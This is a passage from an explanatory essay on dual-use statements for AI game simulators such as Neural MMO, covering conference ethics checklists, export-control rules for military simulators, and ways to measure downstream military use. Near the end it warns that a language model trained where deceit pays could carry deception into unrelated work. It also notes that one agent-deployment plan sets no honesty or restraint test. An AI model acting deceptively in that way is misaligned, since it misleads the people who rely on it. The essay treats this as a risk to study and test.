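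It may never learn anything like that. AlphaGo, the company's best-known game program, contributed methods to later scientific systems, and the EVE work could do the same. Moufarek and Bolton don't specify whether trained EVE agents or only the methods behind them would go into other products. They report no results from the offline copy so far. They make the final stage depend on the agents' abilities, but they name no test of honesty or restraint that an agent would have to pass first.

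## What should a dual-use statement for a game simulator say?

Conference rules shape much of what AI researchers write about the misuse of their work. An influential set comes from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning. In 2020 its organisers told every author to add a section on the broader impact of the research, positive and negative. The section didn't count towards the page limit. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the section did not apply to them.

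A year later, the organisers replaced the separate section with a checklist, which NeurIPS (2021) developed with dozens of researchers and with experts in AI ethics. In one item, authors stated whether they had discussed negative impacts. Any such discussion now took up space in the paper itself, although authors got an extra page for this and other new requirements.

In 2023, when Neural MMO 2.0 appeared, NeurIPS expected authors to discuss possible harms and ways to reduce any they found (*2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers*, 2023). The makers of Neural MMO mentioned misuse only to dismiss the concern, so they identified no harm to reduce.

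### The direct path

The current checklist is part of the NeurIPS (2026) paper template. Authors answer each question with yes, no or N/A and justify the answer in a sentence or two. The organisers reject any paper without the checklist, but they don't normally reject one for answering no or N/A. On broader impacts, they expect much of the research to be far from any application and ask authors to point out harms only where there is a "direct path" to them. For example, they say that somebody who improves an image generator should mention that it could produce deepfakes, but that somebody who invents a general algorithm for training neural networks needn't mention that it would help people train deepfake generators faster.

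This test keeps statements short by leaving out the routes to harm that matter most for games. It would require only a very short statement for Neural MMO. No direct path leads from a policy that casts spells on a grid to a weapon. The training software resembles the general algorithm in the example, and its path to harm is also indirect because somebody else would have to modify it first. Yet the Army's TigerClaw scenario was built by adapting a commercial game, and military researchers have reused public algorithms and libraries.

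The NeurIPS Code of Ethics goes further, directing researchers to consider foreseeable situations in which people could use or misuse their technology to injure or kill. It also bars research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. It recommends that licences for released models include their intended use and limitations, but Neural MMO's MIT licence includes neither. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language processing, encourages authors to discuss risks if they "see a path" to an application, without requiring the path to be direct.

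### What authors write

Ashurst and colleagues collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138, so the Neural MMO paragraph, at about 130 words, is of ordinary length. About 10 per cent of the papers effectively opted out. The rate was 25 per cent in theory and 2 per cent in applications, roughly as one would expect if authors judged by how far their work was from practical use. The statements contained an average of 4.6 words for positive things and 3.6 for negative things, though the researchers call this a crude measure.

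Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) read 300 of the statements closely. In Ashurst and colleagues' summary of that work, the most common concerns were bias (24 per cent), robustness and reliability (21 per cent) and privacy (19 per cent), followed by the environment, interpretability and labour. Military use isn't on the list. Some authors left out negative effects or stated that there were none. A separate survey found that most authors spent less than two hours on their statements.

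More recent studies suggest that requiring a statement doesn't make it thoughtful. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compared two music conferences. Where the statement was optional, 37 of 133 papers had one, and 29 of those discussed actual implications. Where it was compulsory, 49 of the 50 AI papers had one, but most authors just followed the guidelines' wording and wrote about funding and consent. In prominent papers on music generation, Barnett and colleagues often found authors defending their work against criticism in advance.

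Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 3,214 checklists from a 2025 conference on language processing. In the main track, 53 per cent of authors dismissed the question about risks. Authors who answer no to a question have to explain why, but 44.9 per cent of these explanations were empty or no longer than ten words. Length is a poor test of quality, since "we prove a theorem about sorting" may be all there is to say. A better sign of carelessness is that some authors contradicted themselves, for example by denying that they had created any data or software and then confirming that they had documented it. (Jinnath and Zhao give the share of such checklists as 6 per cent in one place and 15.5 per cent in another.)

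A similar weakness appears in research where the harm is obvious, so remoteness from harm may not fully explain it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of papers on AI agents that attack computer systems, found that 57 per cent of the papers acknowledged dual use and only 15 per cent reported countermeasures.

*PotARCin* (September 2026), a test of abstract reasoning, makes an argument close to Neural MMO's. It answers N/A on broader impacts because it evaluates models on abstract tasks and is not expected to have "a large societal impact". That may well be right, but the answer gives a reader no way to check. The studies of such statements don't help, because they measure length, topics and compliance rather than whether the predictions came true.

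### Where export law draws the line

Governments face a similar problem when they decide which simulators count as military goods. About 40 states coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement and write its common list of military items, the *Munitions List* (2022), into national law. An older version of the list, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes item ML14 as "specialised equipment for military training or for simulating military scenarios". Current versions cover this equipment and also simulators for training people to use firearms and other weapons. The notes to the item include image-generating and interactive systems for simulators, if they are specially designed or modified for military use. A separate item, ML21, applies a similar test to software.

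An unmodified grid game with spears and spells doesn't meet this description, since nobody specialised it for military training. A version rebuilt around a real brigade, its weapons and a map of the ground it plans to attack probably would, even with the same square tiles, because somebody modified it to simulate a military scenario.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), an article is on the US Munitions List if the list names it or if it falls under a catch-all paragraph for things "specially designed" for a controlled purpose. Category IX of the list covers military training. A note there exempts "combat games" from the controls on training equipment if they contain no "item signatures" and none of the military tactics or procedures that the regulations cover (eCFR, the government's online edition). An item signature is presumably something like the radar or heat signature of a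 particular aircraft. Neural MMO has no such signatures and teaches no military procedures, so the exemption seems to fit it.

But that exception applies to training equipment. The next paragraph of Category IX, on simulators, covers software that "can be used to" model battle management, military test scenarios or the effects of weapons on the list. Because this wording is about what software can do, whatever its makers designed it for, a very literal reading could cover many strategy games. It is still unlikely to cover Neural MMO as released, because no commander directs the characters and their weapons, such as spears, are not on the list. It would be much more likely to cover a version with real units and weapon ranges, even if the developer took every number from public sources. A developer who is unsure which rules apply can ask the government for a ruling.

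Items that Category IX leaves out may fall under the Commerce Department's rules. Entry 0A614, reproduced in *Classification Details*, covers other equipment "specially designed" for military training. According to BIS's *Specially Designed Decision Tool Glossary*, items that are subject to those rules but have no entry of their own go into a residual class called EAR99. Openly published software is mostly not subject to the rules, so the original Neural MMO probably isn't either.

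Some categories of the US list control items under development because the Defense Department funds them. Category IX has no such provision, so the Navy's grant would not by itself make Neural MMO a controlled simulator, but using classified information to develop it would.

These laws support part of the makers' case, since legislators also thought that an ordinary combat game is different from a military trainer. But the rules draw the line mainly by purpose in ML14 and 0A614, and by possible use in the American paragraph on simulators, rather than by realism. The rules also come from a time when "military training" meant training people, and the older notes to ML14 list equipment such as flight simulators and gunnery trainers. Checking the lists doesn't tell an exporter whether a game can train a dangerous AI.

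The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) run a joint programme on responsible innovation in AI for civilian researchers, whom export law rarely affects, and for teachers and students. The two organisations encourage participants to consider how others could divert or misuse civilian work in ways that threaten peace and security, and what its creators can do about it. For a game developer, this means thinking about misuse while designing the game, because the code is often already public by the time the developer fills in a conference checklist.

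### The case for saying little

Anyone can invent a chain of events that leads from a piece of research to a disaster. A faster way to multiply matrices, for example, would help to train a weapon. If authors had to list every such chain, readers would struggle to find the serious warnings. The 2020 statements already came to about 320,000 words, and only a few of those papers can have needed urgent attention. Overstatement can also hurt authors, who may lose funding or users over a risk that nobody has shown to exist. The "direct path" rule is a reasonable attempt to deal with these problems.

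Readers can't judge from Neural MMO's abstraction how hard the game would be to adapt, so a dual-use statement that describes the original game accurately can still mislead them about what people will do with the code.

Authors also judge their own work. They know it better than anyone else, but they have a stake in the conclusion. Ashurst and colleagues mention that researchers may focus on minor risks, or on those that don't threaten their own interests. A game's makers may also lack the relevant knowledge. Someone who has spent six years balancing fishing and archery won't necessarily know what a military planner would find useful. Spending an hour with a war-game designer would probably improve the statement more than writing another page.

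A brief statement can meet these objections if someone else could check its claims. "Sufficiently removed" fails this test because no observation would count against it.

### Measuring who uses a game

*Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) shows how to check claims about later use. The team linked papers from a leading computer-vision conference to the patents that cite them, then read a sample closely and ran automated searches of the whole collection. Most of the papers and patents helped to target human bodies or body parts. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance rose fivefold. Some of that rise may reflect the growth of the field, and a citation in a patent doesn't prove that the inventor needed the paper. Still, the method relies on a record of what happened rather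 than on researchers' expectations.

For an open-source game, patents would be only one source of evidence of use. Others include modified copies on code-sharing sites, programs that list the game as a component, papers that cite it and public contracts that mention it. An investigator could sort a random sample of these into projects that run the code, projects that reuse a method first published with the game, and projects that only mention it, which would not count as use.

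Suppose the investigator examines 100 randomly chosen projects that run the code and finds no military ones. If a share p of all such projects were military, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰,

which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.03. The sample would therefore be good evidence that fewer than 3 per cent of the visible projects are military. Among 1,000 projects, that would still leave room for almost 30. Secret work wouldn't appear in the sample at all, and recent work might not appear yet, so the result would be a lower limit on military interest.

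The count also has to allow for alternatives. If a defence contractor trains agents with PufferLib, but using another public library would have delayed the work by a week, then Neural MMO's contribution is the week saved.

The makers are well placed to collect such information. According to Suárez and colleagues, by 2023 their competitions had attracted more than 1,200 users and nearly 1,000 people had joined the project's online community. The makers could ask these people what else they use the software for. People with something to hide wouldn't reply, but the survey would still be better than having no information.

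### The Neural MMO paragraph, redrafted

The original paragraph treats the platform as one thing with one risk. A redraft could make separate claims about what people might take from it:

> The released policies take Neural MMO's own tiles, items and characters as input and choose actions from its menus. Nobody has tested them on a real device or market, and the developers expect them to be useless there. The training software also works with other simulations, which could include military ones. It saves time, but its users could get similar results with other public libraries. Anyone may change the game. Turning it into a realistic simulator of war or trade would take about as much work as building one from other free software. This statement does not cover such a version, and whoever builds one should assess it separately. A language model trained on the game could carry habits such as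 deceit into other work. The model's developers should test for this before releasing it. The US Office of Naval Research funded part of this project. This statement applies to version 2.0.

This version is about 150 words long, some 20 more than the original. It leaves out the explanation that combat makes the game easier to watch, because that has no bearing on misuse. The sentence about human data and paid artwork belongs under a separate heading. The makers would also have to add any military users they know of, because no outsider can do that for them.

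Each of the four claims could turn out to be false:

| Claim about | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Released weights learn an outside task no faster than random weights | Released weights give a large head start on several outside tasks |
| Methods and software | Other libraries train equally good agents in a public war game with a little more effort | A military project succeeds with this software after serious attempts with the alternatives fail |
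| Modified versions | Experienced developers estimate similar work for both starting points | A team builds a realistic simulator mostly from Neural MMO's code in a fraction of the usual time |
| Language models | Models trained where deceit pays lie more in unrelated work | Repeated large experiments find no difference |

The policy claim is the easiest to test. A researcher could put the same adapter around two copies of the network, one with the released weights and one with random weights, and train both on a harmless outside task such as guiding a simulated robot past moving obstacles. If the copies need n₁ and n₀ practice steps to reach the same score, the released weights save

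s = 1 − n₁/n₀.

If training takes 80 million steps instead of 100 million, s is 0.2. That would be real transfer and would prove the word "useless" wrong. But it would help a misuser very little, because Choe and colleagues needed under ten hours on a desktop computer for 100 million steps in their Survival game, so at that speed the saving is about two hours. The makers should therefore decide before the test how large a saving they would consider important. Choe and colleagues have published policies from several stages of training, so outsiders could also test whether more practice in the game makes the weights more useful elsewhere.

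The evidence for the claim about the software is already fairly good, since TigerClaw and Atlatl managed with other public libraries, but the claim could become false as PufferLib improves. A statement about software therefore needs a version number, and its authors should revisit it when they release a much faster version.

The claim about modified versions is the least certain. As programming gets easier, it becomes easier to turn Neural MMO into something else, but also to write a suitable simulator from scratch, which reduces the advantage of starting with Neural MMO. Nobody has compared the two approaches. A developer could do so without building a military simulator, by rebuilding the game around a civilian task of similar difficulty, such as coordinating ambulances on a real street map, and recording how much of the original code remains.

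Unlike the statement's other claims, the one about language models warns of a risk, which researchers have so far seen only in related experiments. If an experiment found no transfer, the makers could delete the warning. Until somebody runs that experiment, a mistaken warning would lead the few developers who train language models on the game to run one unnecessary test, while a mistaken reassurance could leave a deceptive model in use.
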